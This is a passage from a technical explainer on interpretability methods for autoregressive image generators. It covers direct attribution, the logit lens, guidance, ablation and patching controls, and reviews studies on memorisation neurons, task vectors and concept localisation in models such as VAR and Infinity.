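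However, the mean gives a token with almost no probability the same weight as the most probable one. Suppose A has two tokens with scores 5 and 1, and B has two tokens with scores of 4 each. B has the higher mean, 4 against 3, even though A's first token alone is more probable than both of B's tokens combined. The log ratio of summed probabilities is +0.33, which correctly favours A.

That log ratio does not split into a sum over components, because adding up probabilities means exponentiating the scores first. There is a way to get close. Let q(v) be token v's share of its own set's probability at the last layer. Then

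log P(A) − log P(B) = [Σ q(v) logit(v) over A − Σ q(v) logit(v) over B] + [H(A) − H(B)]

where H is the entropy of the shares within a set, measured with natural logarithms. With the shares held at their final values, the first bracket is a difference of weighted means and splits exactly. The second bracket belongs to no component. In the example, the weighted means differ by 0.93 and the entropies by −0.60, which together give 0.33.

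| What is compared | Exact sum over components? |
|---|---|
| Scores of two tokens | Yes |
| Mean scores of two sets | Yes |
| Weighted means with fixed shares | Yes |
| Log ratio of summed probabilities | No, the entropy difference is left over |
| Probabilities of two tokens or sets | No |
| Any of the exact quantities, averaged over cells | Yes, if each cell keeps its own r |

It is sensible to state the outcome as a log ratio, attribute the weighted means to components, and report the leftover beside them. The shares q differ from image to image, so the direction does too. When averaging over many images, it is safer to use one fixed set of weights and to check that the plain mean gives roughly the same top components.

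### Guidance mixes two runs

Guidance, the mixing of a prompted and an unprompted run, also changes the attribution. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Janus*, the predecessor of Janus-Pro, set its strength s to 5 by default, so the guided score is five times the prompted score minus four times the unprompted one. Every component appears in both runs, so its contribution to the guided score is

s × (contribution with prompt) + (1 − s) × (contribution without prompt)

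Each run needs its own normalisation scale. Suppose the toy model's numbers come from the prompted run, and the unprompted run gives the values in the third column:

| Component | With prompt | Without prompt | Guided, s = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Head A | −1.2 | −1.0 | −2.0 |
| First MLP | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Head B | 3.2 | 0.8 | 12.8 |
| Second MLP | 1.0 | 0.6 | 2.6 |
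| Total | 3.0 | 0.4 | 13.4 |

Components whose contributions are the same with and without the prompt keep those contributions, while guidance multiplies every difference between the runs by five. This can change a contribution's sign. A head that adds 1.0 to sky minus grass with the prompt and 1.5 without it contributes −1.0 to the guided score. The head raises sky relative to grass in each run, yet it moves the guided choice towards grass. Attribution on the prompted run alone explains only what the model computes when it has the prompt. Explaining the token that the generator drew requires the mixture of both runs.

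In VAR, the guidance strength s also changes during generation. At the coarsest scale, s is 1, so the unprompted run has no effect. Under the default setting, s then rises in equal steps to 2.5 at the finest of the ten scales. Contributions at different scales are therefore not comparable until the researcher accounts for s.

### Output heads that break the sum

Everything so far assumes that the output head is a matrix with one row per token. Of the three models below, only VAR closely fits this description.

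**Janus-Pro.** According to *Janus-Pro*, the model keeps the architecture of Janus. DeepSeek, which developed both models, built the Janus image head from two matrices with a nonlinear function, GELU, between them. GELU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and shrinks strongly negative ones almost to zero. The output rows are in the second matrix, so they score the output of GELU rather than the hidden state. A lens reading still works because it runs the whole head, but a component's score is no longer a single dot product.

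Suppose one component pushes a unit inside the head up by 2 and another pushes it down by 2. Applying GELU to each contribution separately gives 1.9545 and −0.0455, which add up to 1.909. But the two contributions cancel, so the unit's actual input and output are both zero.

GELU multiplies its input z by a factor Φ(z) between 0 and 1. Holding each factor at its value from the actual run, similar to freezing r, makes the head linear again, so the contributions add up. In the example, the factor is 0.5, so the two components get +1 and −1.

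But this division is a convention, and removing the components one at a time gives different results. Removing the upward push would lower the unit's output by only 0.05, while removing the downward push would raise it by 1.95. A careful study of Janus-Pro would therefore also subtract each important component from the final state, rerun only the output head, and check whether the ranking holds.

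According to *DiverseAR* (2025), VAR predicts its tokens with a classifier that has one class per codebook entry. The classifier is linear, so the contributions add up exactly to the token's score. In *basic_var.py* from VARestorer, a third-party copy of code from this model family, the final normalisation takes a scale and a shift from the class label or prompt. The scale changes the adjusted output rows, so the same attention head output can contribute different amounts under two class labels. The shift adds a term that comes directly from the label rather than from any layer, so it has to be listed separately. The code also multiplies each attention and MLP output by label-dependent numbers before adding it to the residual stream, so attribution has to use the multiplied outputs.

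**Infinity** predicts bits, so it has no token scores to divide. According to *Infinity*, scoring every token of a 32-bit codebook from a state of 2,048 numbers would take 8.8 trillion parameters, while one yes-or-no classifier per bit takes 0.13 million in total. The smaller figure matches two rows of 2,048 weights per bit, which suggests that the classifiers are linear. If they are, each bit's score can be divided among the components as a token's score is.

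The log probability of a whole token does not split this way. The comparison of two tokens still does, because the model predicts the bits in parallel and the nonlinear parts cancel. Write b(j) for the score of bit j being 1 minus its score for 0. If sky were the token 0110 and grass 0011, they would differ in the second and fourth bits, and

log [p(sky) / p(grass)] = b(2) − b(4)

The bits on which the tokens agree cancel out. Comparing sets of tokens brings back the entropy problem, unless a single bit separates A from B. There may be no such bit, because a bit need not correspond to a recognisable feature such as dark fur.

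### The precedent in image classifiers

The closest work to this kind of analysis in vision is *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space* (Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig, 2023), which projects hidden states and weights onto class labels rather than image tokens.

The vision transformers that the researchers studied cut a picture into patches and turn each patch into an embedding. Each model also has an extra class position, whose final state normally goes to an output head with one row per class. The researchers applied this head to the patch positions too, at every depth. They tested seven models, which differed in patch size, number of layers and training, on five random images per class from ImageNet-S, a part of ImageNet with outlines of the labelled objects.

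Reading a class from a patch position often worked, even though most of these models were never trained to predict classes there. After the last block (one attention layer and one MLP), the correct class ranked first at 61% of patch positions in ViT-B/32, the basic 12-block model with large patches. The figure was 73% in a 24-block model and 52% in one that averages the patch positions instead of using a class position. In the six models tested on ImageNet-S labels, the correct class ranked first at one or more patch positions in 96% to 99% of images, although the models classified only 82% to 86% of images correctly. With so many positions, this could fairly easily happen by chance at one of them, but models with random weights did significantly worse.

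When the researchers blocked attention between patches in ViT-B/32, the share of patch positions where the correct class ranked first fell from 61% to 0.1%. Blocking what patches received from the class position had no effect. Information also travelled between the object and its surroundings. Without the background patches, the share for object patches fell from 72% to 45%. The share for background patches fell from 56% to 39% without the object, so the model could often identify an object from its setting alone.

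Vilas and colleagues then compared attention and MLP layers in several ways:

- They applied the output head to each layer's own output and counted how often the correct class scored higher than in the layer's input. Attention layers did better than chance at some depths. MLP layers were below chance until a peak near the second-to-last block, except in the averaging model.
- They applied the output head to the layers' weights, which requires no image. In late blocks, the MLP vectors matched class rows more closely than the attention vectors did. One neuron in block 11 of ViT-B/32 favoured five reptiles, among them the alligator and the green lizard. Another favoured strawberry, pineapple, tray and banana.
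- They checked whether the five most active vectors in a layer favoured the correct class. At their peaks, attention layers generally passed this test at more positions than MLP layers did. In the second-to-last MLP layers, agreement was higher for correctly classified images than for misclassified ones, again except in the averaging model.
- They compared each layer's top class with those of its five most active vectors. In the second-to-last MLP layers, at least one of the five matched in 50% to 70% of cases. In attention layers, more than 70% of the predictions matched none of them in nearly all models.

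Attention thus contributed more weakly, earlier and more widely than the MLPs, which contributed strongly in late layers. Single neurons also explained a late MLP better than single vectors explained an attention layer. But these results count positions and matches rather than dividing up a score, so they cannot show what share of a classification came from each layer.

Vilas and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each layer and position. In some inner layers, these classifiers generally recognised the class better than the model's own output head did, but their scores did not predict which patches mattered for the model's decision. Importance maps built with the output head did predict this, and removing up to 60% of the least important patches left ViT-B/32's accuracy intact or improved it.

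It is an open question whether the same division of labour holds in image generators. A classifier produces one answer for the whole picture, while a generator predicts a separate token for each cell and must often choose between near-duplicates. The late MLPs might contribute more to that choice, or attention might, by copying texture from neighbouring cells.

Later studies apply direct attribution to vision more literally, but they still score labels or words. Joseph's *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems* presents Prisma, a software library that includes direct attribution by layer and by head. In a single example on one image classifier, the scores for the class labels "tabby cat" and "collie" began to separate from the score for "banana" at the eighth layer.

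*(How) Do MLLMs Report Bistable Images Like Humans?* (2026) compares the scores for the word fragments "bird" and "rabb" in a model that describes pictures. The output is a word, but choosing it is a visual decision because the pictures can be seen either way. Attention contributed strongly in layers 20 to 26, mostly from the image positions. The study also ranked heads by their contribution to the "bird" score minus the "rabb" score. The heads at both ends of the ranking attended to parts of the drawing that fit one interpretation. In the last layers, MLP contributions went in both directions.

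A ranking like this can overstate how much a few heads matter. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that most of the top-ranked heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B, another model that outputs text, carried words related to the picture. But removing any one head made no significant difference for most samples, which suggests that the function is spread across many heads.

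Negative contributions deserve as much attention as positive ones. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) studies a transformer that fills grids with digits under Sudoku-like constraints. Certain heads specialise in a group of rows, columns or boxes. If a column already contains a digit, the column's head lowers that digit's score in all of the column's cells and slightly raises it in neighbouring columns. An analysis that listed only the components that raise the chosen digit's score would miss how the model ruled out the others. An image generator might likewise produce dark fur partly because some heads lower the scores of light-fur tokens.

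Direct attribution credits an MLP's whole output to that MLP's layer, even if the output depends on features computed in earlier layers. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) tried to trace the credit back to those earlier layers. They trained a stand-in for each MLP in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Each stand-in rebuilds the MLP's output from features in the same layer and all earlier ones, so the output can be divided by the layer where the features originated. Most of the credit stayed with the MLP's own layer at patch positions but spread over many earlier layers at the class position. Keeping only the four highest-scoring of the 12 layer terms in the final representation recovered the original classification accuracy, while removing just the highest-scoring one reduced it substantially. The stand-ins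 are approximations that reproduced, on average, between 85% and 95% of the variation in the MLP outputs.

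## Testing whether the identified units drive the image

In the toy model, direct attribution attributes 3.2 of the sky-minus-grass difference to head B, but it can't show how the second MLP would respond without that head.

Suppose a researcher removes head B and runs the rest of the model again. The second MLP now receives (0.6, 1.2) instead of (2.0, 1.0), and the result depends on how it responds:

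| Second MLP's output without head B | Sky minus grass | Drop from removing head B |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0), as before | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| (1.5, 0) | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| (−0.5, 0) | −2.2 | 5.2 |

Direct attribution gives head B the same 3.2 in every row. If the MLP outputs (1.5, 0) after head B is removed, it makes up for most of the loss and sky remains the top token. If it outputs (−0.5, 0), the MLP's contribution had depended on head B, so removing the head has a larger effect than the head's own contribution.

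An image generator has many more of these indirect routes. An early-layer head might bring the word "beach" to a cell in a form that matches no output row. Its direct attribution would be close to zero, yet a later MLP could turn the information into a high score for sky. Lens readings and direct attribution therefore suggest which components to test by changing them and running the model.

### Ablation, patching and controls

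Zero ablation replaces a component's output with a vector of zeros. Mean ablation replaces it with the component's average output over many images. The two can give very different results. Suppose a head adds about (1, 0) at some cell on every image, plus or minus 0.2 depending on the image. Zero ablation removes the constant part along with the variation, and later layers may fail just because they have always received that constant. Mean ablation removes only the variation. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* uses mean ablation for this reason.

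In an image generator, it makes sense to average a head's output separately for each cell, and in VAR for each scale. Otherwise the average mixes the head's usual output near the top of the picture, where sky is common, with its usual output near the bottom. Even then, the average may be a vector that no real image produces, such as the midpoint between the head's outputs for dark and light fur.

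Patching avoids this by using an output from another real run. For example, a researcher could run a generator on "a black cat" and on "a white cat", then copy one head's output from the black-cat run into the white-cat run. With D for the log ratio of dark-fur to light-fur tokens, the share of the difference that the head carries over is

share = [D(patched) − D(white)] / [D(black) − D(white)]

If D is −2 for the white cat, 3 for the black cat and 0 after patching, then patching moves D by 2 of the 5 points between the two runs, a share of 40%. Patching the head's output from the black-cat run into the white-cat run tests whether that output is enough to shift the choice, while ablating the head in the black-cat run tests whether the choice depends on it.

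In a token-by-token generator, the researcher has to keep the earlier tokens the same in every run to measure the effect on the choice of a particular token. Letting the model generate freely afterwards shows the effect on the whole image.

Removing almost any large group of units does some harm, so the selected units should be compared with random groups of the same size from the same layers. An early head can influence everything after it, while a head in the last layer affects only the output at its own position. Drawing the random units from the whole network would confuse the effect of depth with the effect of choosing the right units.

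Researchers have run such interventions on several models that output image tokens. In all the studies below, they judged the finished images and did not project hidden states onto tokens.

### Supplying a task through attention heads

MAE-VQGAN normally needs an example on its canvas to show which operation to apply to a new image. In *Finding Visual Task Vectors*, Hojel, Bai and colleagues (2024) tested whether attention-head outputs could replace the example. They ran the model on canvases with examples and averaged each head's output at each position, separately for each task. They then gave the model only a new image and a blank quarter of the canvas, and patched some of these averages into the run. They call the averages that make the model perform a task "task vectors".

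Choosing where to patch is difficult because the model has 32 attention layers with 16 heads each, which gives 2⁵¹² possible sets of heads even before counting positions. Hojel and colleagues gave each candidate place a probability of being in the set, starting at 27%. At every step, they drew 32 random sets for each of ten images, measured how well the model did the task with each set patched, and raised the probabilities of places that appeared in successful sets. Each search had 600 steps and took 192,000 runs.

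The result was tested on four tasks: segmentation (outlining the main object), brightening a dark photograph, colouring a grey one and filling in a missing square. The measure for segmentation is the overlap between the predicted and true outlines, where higher is better. For the other three tasks, it is the squared error in the decoded pixels, where lower is better.

| Places patched | Segmentation | Brightening | Colouring | Filling in |
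|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, with an example on the canvas | 0.338 | 0.685 | 0.618 | 0.550 |
| Found by the search | 0.353 | 0.458 | 0.453 | 0.480 |
| Largest effects when patched singly | 0.230 | 0.825 | 0.895 | 1.750 |
| Highest task scores | 0.150 | 4.875 | 4.250 | 3.900 |
| Random | 0.170 | 3.000 | 3.025 | 2.350 |

The patched model did better without an example than the original model did with one. The search had two versions, one that chose single positions and one that chose whole quarters of the canvas, and the table gives the better result for each task. The margin in segmentation is small and depends on the version, since the one that chose quarters merely matched the original model.

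The "task score" in the table is the variance of a head's output between tasks divided by its variance within a task. A high score means that the output changes with the task but not much with the picture. The outputs of the top-scoring head formed distinct clusters, one per task. Yet patching the top-scoring places worked worse than patching random ones in all four tasks. Evidently, the task can be readable from a head's output even when patching that output is a poor way to supply the task. Hojel and colleagues point out that the score also reflects side effects of the task, such as the difference in colour between black-and-white outlines and photographs.

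Ranking places by their individual effects worked better than random choice but much worse than the search. This suggests that the value of patching one place depends on the other places patched with it.

The random places are a fairly weak control because they came from the whole network and nobody searched among them for good combinations. Hojel and colleagues made a tougher comparison by running a simpler search twice, once in high-scoring layers and once in randomly chosen layers. The segmentation score fell from 0.320 to 0.090 in the random layers, so location clearly mattered. For colouring, however, the error rose only from 0.555 to 0.568, which was still lower than the original model's. A colouring task vector apparently works in many places, so finding one is weak evidence of where the model normally computes the task.

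The main result has a similar limit. The patched model may have done better than the original because the task vectors pool information from many examples, while the original model had only one. The experiment shows that the patched heads can carry a task, but testing whether the model relies on them in a normal run would require ablating them with the example still on the canvas.

The effect was also spread across both halves of the transformer, the encoder, which reads the visible pieces of the canvas, and the decoder, which fills the blanks. (The tokenizer has a separate encoder and decoder.) Patching only the transformer's encoder gave segmentation scores of 0.09 to 0.14, while patching only its decoder gave 0.29 to 0.34, close to the result for patching both. Hojel and colleagues suggest scoring the predicted image tokens directly in future work, which would show whether a task vector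 changes the right token probabilities before the tokenizer turns the tokens into pixels.

### Neurons that memorise training images

Image generators sometimes reproduce pictures from their training data. Kasliwal, Boenisch and Dziedzic (2025), in *Localizing and Mitigating Memorization in Image Autoregressive Models*, looked for the neurons responsible in VAR and in RAR, a generator that works token by token. Their signal, UnitMem, compares a neuron's strongest average response to any single training image with its mean response to all the others:

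UnitMem = (strongest − mean of others) / (strongest + mean of others)

A neuron scores 0.8 if its response is 9 to one photograph and averages 1 across the rest, and 0 if it responds equally to all of them. The researchers calculated the score on 1% of the ImageNet training images, averaging each response over ten slightly altered copies. They gave the models the correct earlier tokens throughout. They scored each neuron at every scale in VAR, but only at the prediction of the last token in RAR.

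In VAR, high scores appeared in early layers at the coarse scales and moved to deeper layers at finer scales. In RAR, they were concentrated in the middle and later layers. These correlations don't establish that the high-scoring neurons drive the image, because a neuron could respond to one photograph without helping to reproduce it.

Kasliwal and colleagues tested the neurons by halving the incoming weights of those with the highest scores. They then gave the model the first tokens of training images it had probably memorised, let it complete the images, and counted an image as extracted if the completion was nearly a copy. They also measured FID to check whether image quality fell.

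| Model | Neurons changed | Images extracted | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAR-d30 | None | 672 | 1.97 |
| VAR-d30 | Top 10% | 110 | 2.58 |
| RAR-XXL | None | 75 | 1.48 |
| RAR-XXL | Top 1% | 68 | 3.21 |
| RAR-XXL | Top 5% | 26 | 5.12 |
| RAR-XXL | Top 10% | 13 | 7.3 |

VAR lost 84% of its extractable images while its FID rose by only 0.61, so the effect looks fairly specific. In RAR, changing the top 1% of neurons more than doubled the FID but removed only seven of the 75 extractable images. The selected neurons in RAR seem to matter for image generation in general, and extraction may have fallen largely because the model got worse.

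Kasliwal and colleagues report no comparison with random neurons. This omission matters because extraction is easily disrupted. A completion counts only if it stays close to the original over hundreds of tokens, so even a mild disturbance could push many images below the threshold. A good control would halve the weights of random neurons in the same layers, adding more neurons until FID rises as much as it did with the selected ones. If the number of images extracted from VAR then stayed near 672, there would be a strong case that extraction depends on the selected neurons in particular.

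Setting these neurons' weights to zero brought no significant benefit, although it is a more complete intervention than halving them. This result is also hard to reconcile with the idea that the neurons store the images. Kasliwal and colleagues suggest that the models may be robust to missing neurons because training randomly switched some off, or that zeroing did too much general damage. Such robustness would make any single set of neurons look less important than it is.

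### Heads for content and heads for layout

Two equal-sized groups of components can serve as controls for each other, because if removing each group causes a different fault, the number of components removed can't fully explain the faults. Qin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison in *HACK++* while developing a way to save memory in VAR and related models.

They divided the attention heads by what each cell attends to at the last scale. In a "contextual" head, most cells attend to the same few tokens, wherever those tokens lie in the picture. In a "structural" head, each cell attends mainly to positions near its own at earlier scales. They told the two types apart by the variance across cells in the attention each token receives, which is low in contextual heads and high in structural heads. The division hardly changed whether they calibrated with one prompt or class label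 or with 100.

The researchers then zeroed the outputs of equal shares of each type of head, 15% of all heads in VAR-d30 and 30% in Infinity-8B. Without the contextual heads, the images lost content details and often lacked objects requested in the prompt. Without the structural heads, the subject remained roughly recognisable, but shapes were deformed and textures didn't match across scales.

Qin and colleagues show these results only as example images, without measurements or a comparison with removing random heads. They also remove the same number of heads of each type, although the types differ in size. Their settings for Infinity-8B classify 30% of heads as contextual, so removing 30% of all heads would take out every contextual head in one test but fewer than half of the structural heads in the other. The remaining structural heads might compensate for the missing ones. Another problem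 is that zero ablation gives later layers unusual input.

In an earlier version of the work, *Head-Aware KV Cache Compression for Efficient Visual Autoregressive Modeling*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) limited how many earlier tokens each type of head in VAR-d30 could draw on. Image quality stayed high when contextual heads lost up to 90% of their stored tokens, but fell markedly when structural heads lost more than 50%. This supports a real difference in how many earlier tokens each type needs, but a contextual head could need only a few tokens and still be essential to the image.

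HACK++ also includes a swap test. The method uses one rule to choose which tokens to keep in contextual heads and another for structural heads. In HART, a text-to-image generator that works scale by scale, matching the rules to the heads scored 0.680 on ImageReward, a model of human preferences, and swapping the rules scored 0.489. Using the structural rule for every head scored 0.674, so nearly all of the loss came from applying the contextual rule to structural heads. The test is better evidence that structural heads have a special role than that heads divide cleanly into two kinds.

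### Removing a concept from the picture

The most detailed set of controls comes from LoCo, a method that Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing Concepts in Visual Autoregressive Models*, developed to find where a prompt's concept enters the image. It applies to models that generate scale by scale, such as Infinity. LoCo gives a score to every combination of layer, scale and cell, based on how much the attention heads there draw from the words for the concept:

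score = ‖ Σ α(j) v(j) ‖, summed over the concept's words j

Here α(j) is a head's attention weight on word j, and v(j) is the vector that the head reads from it. LoCo joins the sums from all heads in the layer into one long vector, takes its length as the score, and averages the score over many prompts that contain the concept. The length shows how much a cell takes from the concept's words, but not which image tokens or bits this will make more likely.

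Jiang and colleagues tested the identified units with a form of patching. They paired each prompt, such as "The Batman walking in a snowy forest", with a neutral one, "a person walking in a snowy forest". The model received the neutral prompt at the 5% of places with the highest scores and the original prompt everywhere else. They repeated this with the lowest-scoring 5% and a random 5%, and used CLIP to score how well the images matched the concept and the background. The figures for Infinity are averages over 500 prompts.

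| Places that read the neutral prompt | Match with the concept | Match with the background |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.284 | 0.312 |
| Lowest-scoring 5% | 0.282 | 0.311 |
| Random 5% | 0.252 | 0.264 |
| Highest-scoring 5% | 0.185 | 0.311 |

Changing the highest-scoring places weakened the concept about three times as much as changing random ones and left the background almost untouched. The lowest-scoring places are a weak comparison because they barely use the concept's words, so replacing those words there could hardly make a difference.

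The random places are a better test, but they are still not matched, because they came from all layers and scales. According to Jiang and colleagues, 94.7% of the concept signal that LoCo intercepts lies in the first two scales, which contain very few cells, so a random draw would fall mostly in the finer scales. A fair comparison would use random cells from the layers and scales where LoCo intercepts the signal. It is also odd that the random swap hurt the background so much, since the neutral prompt describes the same background.

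LoCo's score identified places to intervene that worked almost as well as those found by direct search. Jiang and colleagues tested every combination of layer and scale by intervention. Intervening on the best region lowered the concept match by 0.102, compared with 0.099 for the places LoCo selected in advance. In MAE-VQGAN, by contrast, the places with the highest task scores worked worse than random ones. This may be because LoCo's score measures the flow of information from particular words and its intervention targets that same flow, while the task score measures any difference between tasks.

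The selected places were also stable across prompts. For four concepts, including Batman and the Eiffel Tower, the sets from different prompts for the same concept overlapped by 84% on average (shared places divided by all places in either set). Sets for different concepts overlapped by 4%, close to the 2.6% expected for two random sets of this size.

As a practical test, Jiang and colleagues tried to stop Infinity-8B from generating nudity. They used 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images and counted nudity detections with an automatic classifier. They also measured FID on 10,000 everyday captions to check whether other images got worse.

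| Version of Infinity-8B | Nudity detections | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 211 | 29.32 |
| Neutral prompt at the selected places | 55 | 52.42 |
| Fine-tuning at the selected places | 75 | 29.90 |
| Fine-tuning of the whole model | 82 | 30.14 |

Swapping the prompt removed about three-quarters of the detections but raised FID from 29.32 to 52.42, a large loss of image quality for an intervention that had left the background match unchanged in the earlier test. The two measures detect different faults, since pictures can still match their descriptions while looking less natural or varied. The everyday captions also cover many scenes that the earlier test did not.

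Fine-tuning the selected places gave a better trade-off, with 75 detections and an FID of 29.90. But it is weaker evidence of location than the swap, because training can make the selected places counteract a concept that the model computes elsewhere. The procedure also penalised changes to unrelated concepts, which would limit the damage wherever the changes were made. Fine-tuning the whole model did nearly as well, with 82 detections and an FID of 30.14.

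The results also depended on how many places were selected. Fine-tuning at 1% of places left 118 detections, while fine-tuning at 10% left 59 but raised FID to 32.14. Testing only one threshold could therefore make the selection look too weak or too destructive. Jiang and colleagues chose 5% by comparing such results, and they acknowledge that other concepts may need more or fewer places.

### Why removing one head can miss the mechanism

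When several heads do the same job, removing them one at a time makes each look useless. This may be why removing single heads from LLaVA-1.5-7B made little difference in the study of image-to-text attention heads, where the model had to name the main object in a photograph. In 80% of cases, no head accounted for more than 5% of the change in the answer's score.

The researchers therefore removed many different groups of heads and recorded the score each time. They then fitted a linear regression that predicts the score based on which heads are present, with one coefficient per head. This can detect heads that substitute for each other. Suppose the score is 1 when at least one of two heads is present and 0 when neither is. Removing one head from the intact model doesn't change the score. But across the four possible combinations, the average score is 1 when the first head is present and 0.5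 when it is absent, and the same holds for the second, so the regression gives each head a coefficient of 0.5.

In ten models that answer in words, the regression explained at least 77% of the variation in scores on average. The unexplained variation includes interactions that a sum can't capture, such as two heads that work only together.

The researchers also used the ranking to count how many heads they had to restore, starting with all of them ablated, to recover 80% of the score. They compared this with how many they had to remove from the intact model to bring the score below 20%. In the two-head example, restoring one head is enough to recover the score, but lowering it requires removing both. In the real models too, the researchers had to remove far more heads than they had to restore. The gap was wider in larger models, probably because they have more redundant heads.

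These results concern words, and image generators may be less redundant, but the weak performance of the one-at-a-time ranking in MAE-VQGAN suggests redundancy there too. The regression is also practical for generators with fixed tokens, because one pass through the model gives the scores at every cell of a training or finished image.

Attention may be an unreliable way to select heads. In the word-producing models, how strongly a head attended to the image did not correlate significantly with its importance. Some early heads in the LLaVA models attended strongly to the image but contributed little. LoCo also accounts for the vectors that a head reads, which may help, but its ranking would still miss a component that processes the concept after another head has brought it in.

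### A protocol for joining projection and intervention

No published study has combined all of these checks with scores for image tokens. For the choice between dark and light fur, in a token-by-token generator with the prompts "a black cat on grass" and "a white cat on grass", the procedure could look like this:

1. State the decision before examining any components. Choose the cells and the token sets A (dark fur) and B (light fur), check the sets by decoding samples, and use the log ratio D as the outcome. Give both runs the same earlier tokens, and use the first cells of fur in the generating order, since later cells could simply copy the colour of their neighbours.
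2. Rank the components on one set of images. Lens readings show between which layers D changes, and direct attribution shows which heads and MLPs write the difference. A regression over random group ablations can add components that work indirectly. Keep other images for the remaining steps, because a ranking will look better on the images that produced it.
3. Intervene on groups of increasing size, such as the top 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 heads. Apply mean ablation in the black-cat run to see whether the model needs them. Then patch their outputs into the white-cat run to see whether they are enough to change the choice. If the generator uses guidance, intervene in both the prompted and the unprompted run, or report the two separately.
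4. Compare each group with about 100 random groups that have the same number of heads in every layer and act at the same cells. Also patch in outputs from a second black-cat run with a different background. D should hardly move when the source and the target agree about the fur, so a large shift would mean that patching itself disturbs the model.
5. Measure damage elsewhere. At the chosen cells, check how much probability A and B still have together. At background cells, check an unrelated decision, such as grass against sand. Then let the model generate freely and measure FID on prompts without cats. Where possible, compare the selected and random groups at equal levels of damage.
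6. Set the direct attribution of each group beside its effect in the experiment, as in the table below.

| Direct attribution | Effect of ablation on D | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High | Larger than in the random groups | The group writes the decision, and the model depends on it |
| High | Similar to the random groups | Other components replace the group, or later layers adjust to its absence |
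| Low | Larger than in the random groups | The group acts through later layers or other cells |
| Low | Similar to the random groups | The group is probably not involved, unless it has backups outside the group |

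## Why intermediate states may not match the output tokens

A lens reading assumes that a middle layer already stores the upcoming token along the direction that the output head uses for it. If the output row for sky is (2, 0), a middle layer that already encodes sky should produce a state with a large first number. Training doesn't require this before the last layer, because it compares only the final scores with the correct token and adjusts every earlier layer for its effect on those scores. A middle layer can therefore store the token in any form that later layers can convert.

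The assumption is plausible because whatever a layer adds to the residual stream along the row for sky stays there unless a later layer cancels it. One easy solution for the model is therefore to write the answer early and in its final form, but there are others. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, calls the assumption a critical limitation of the lens.

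### A layer that swaps two numbers

In the toy model, the output rows are (2, 0) for sky, (0, 2) for grass and (1, 1) for sand, and the state after layer 1 is (0.6, 1.2). Suppose layer 2 swaps the two numbers in any state it receives.

| | Vector | Sky | Grass | Sand | Sky minus grass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State after layer 1 | (0.6, 1.2) | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.8 | −1.2 |
| Added by layer 2 | (0.6, −0.6) | 1.2 | −1.2 | 0 | 2.4 |
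| State after layer 2 | (1.2, 0.6) | 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 1.2 |

The lens reading after layer 1 gives grass 54% and sky 16%. But the output was already certain to be sky, because layer 2 treats every state the same way and a larger second number after layer 1 always leads to sky. Direct attribution is misleading in the same way. It assigns 2.4 to layer 2 and −1.2 to the state before it, as if layer 2 had changed the result from grass to sky. The two terms add up to the correct total of 1.2, so checking the sum doesn't reveal the problem.

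An MLP layer needs only two neurons to do this. One is active when the second number is larger, and the other when the first is larger. For the state (0.6, 1.2), the first neuron has an activation of 0.6 and adds 0.6 × (1, −1), so it gets the entire credit of 2.4. It would look like a sky detector, although it only converts the choice made in layer 1.

Ablation doesn't expose the error either. Removing layer 2 leaves (0.6, 1.2), so grass wins and the difference drops by 2.4. The model does need layer 2, but to convert the state rather than to choose the answer. Patching is more informative here. If a researcher copies the layer-1 state (1.2, 0.6) from a run that ended in grass into the sky run, layer 2 turns it into (0.6, 1.2) and the model outputs grass. The state after layer 1 therefore determines the output. If layer 2 had instead fetched the answer from another position, the patch would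 have had little effect.

Decoding an intermediate state can also give an uninformative result rather than a wrong one. This happens if each state has a third number and every output row has a zero in that place. Layer 1 writes (0, 0, 1) for sky or (0, 0, −1) for grass, and layer 2 then adds (1.2, 0, 0) for sky or (0, 1.2, 0) for grass. After layer 1, all three tokens have a score of 0 and a probability of one third. Direct attribution therefore assigns layer 1 a contribution of zero, even though its output determines which token layer 2 raises.

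Real output heads probably have few directions that don't affect their scores at all. LlamaGen's head has far more output rows than its hidden states have dimensions, so a change in almost any direction will change some scores. But those changes may be unrelated to the final token. In language models, *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) estimates that the output head responds to fewer than 20 effective dimensions of variation on tightly constrained prompts, out of the thousands in the residual stream.

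### How late the answer appears in language models

*Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) reports that hidden states line up with token directions only in the last few layers. Its evidence comes entirely from language models. In one test, Oskin asked whether the output of a component in the middle of the network matches what a later component responds to. He put each token into many contexts and averaged the states it produced at the later component's layer. When both were described in terms of these averages, their correlation was +0.28. When the middle component's output was described through the output head instead, the correlation for the same pairs was −0.02, because the comparison mixed two sets of coordinates.

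Oskin (2026) measured the timing in an earlier paper, *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, after training nine 12-layer GPT-2-type models and analysing the five that were usable. In lens readings, the settling layer averaged 9.2. At 39% of positions, the final token became the top prediction only at the last layer.

Oskin also passed the output of each attention and MLP layer through the output head and measured the angle between the resulting scores and the model's final scores. An angle of 90° means the two are unrelated. Attention stayed between 75° and 96° at every depth, while the MLP layers stayed near 85° through most of the network and fell to about 55° by the end. Direct attribution therefore assigned almost none of the final token's score to attention and about a third of it to the last MLP. But attention must still matter, because it is the only way information from earlier words reaches a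 position.

Oskin thinks this arrangement keeps the predictions of different positions from blurring together when attention averages their vectors, as they would if the vectors pointed along token directions. Turning the vectors by 10° towards the output directions did 64 times as much damage to the model's predictions as a random turn of the same size. When each position kept its own turned vector and nothing was averaged, the two turns did about equal damage. Image generators also average vectors across cells, so token predictions may stay out of their middle layers for a similar reason, but this needs to be tested on image tokens.

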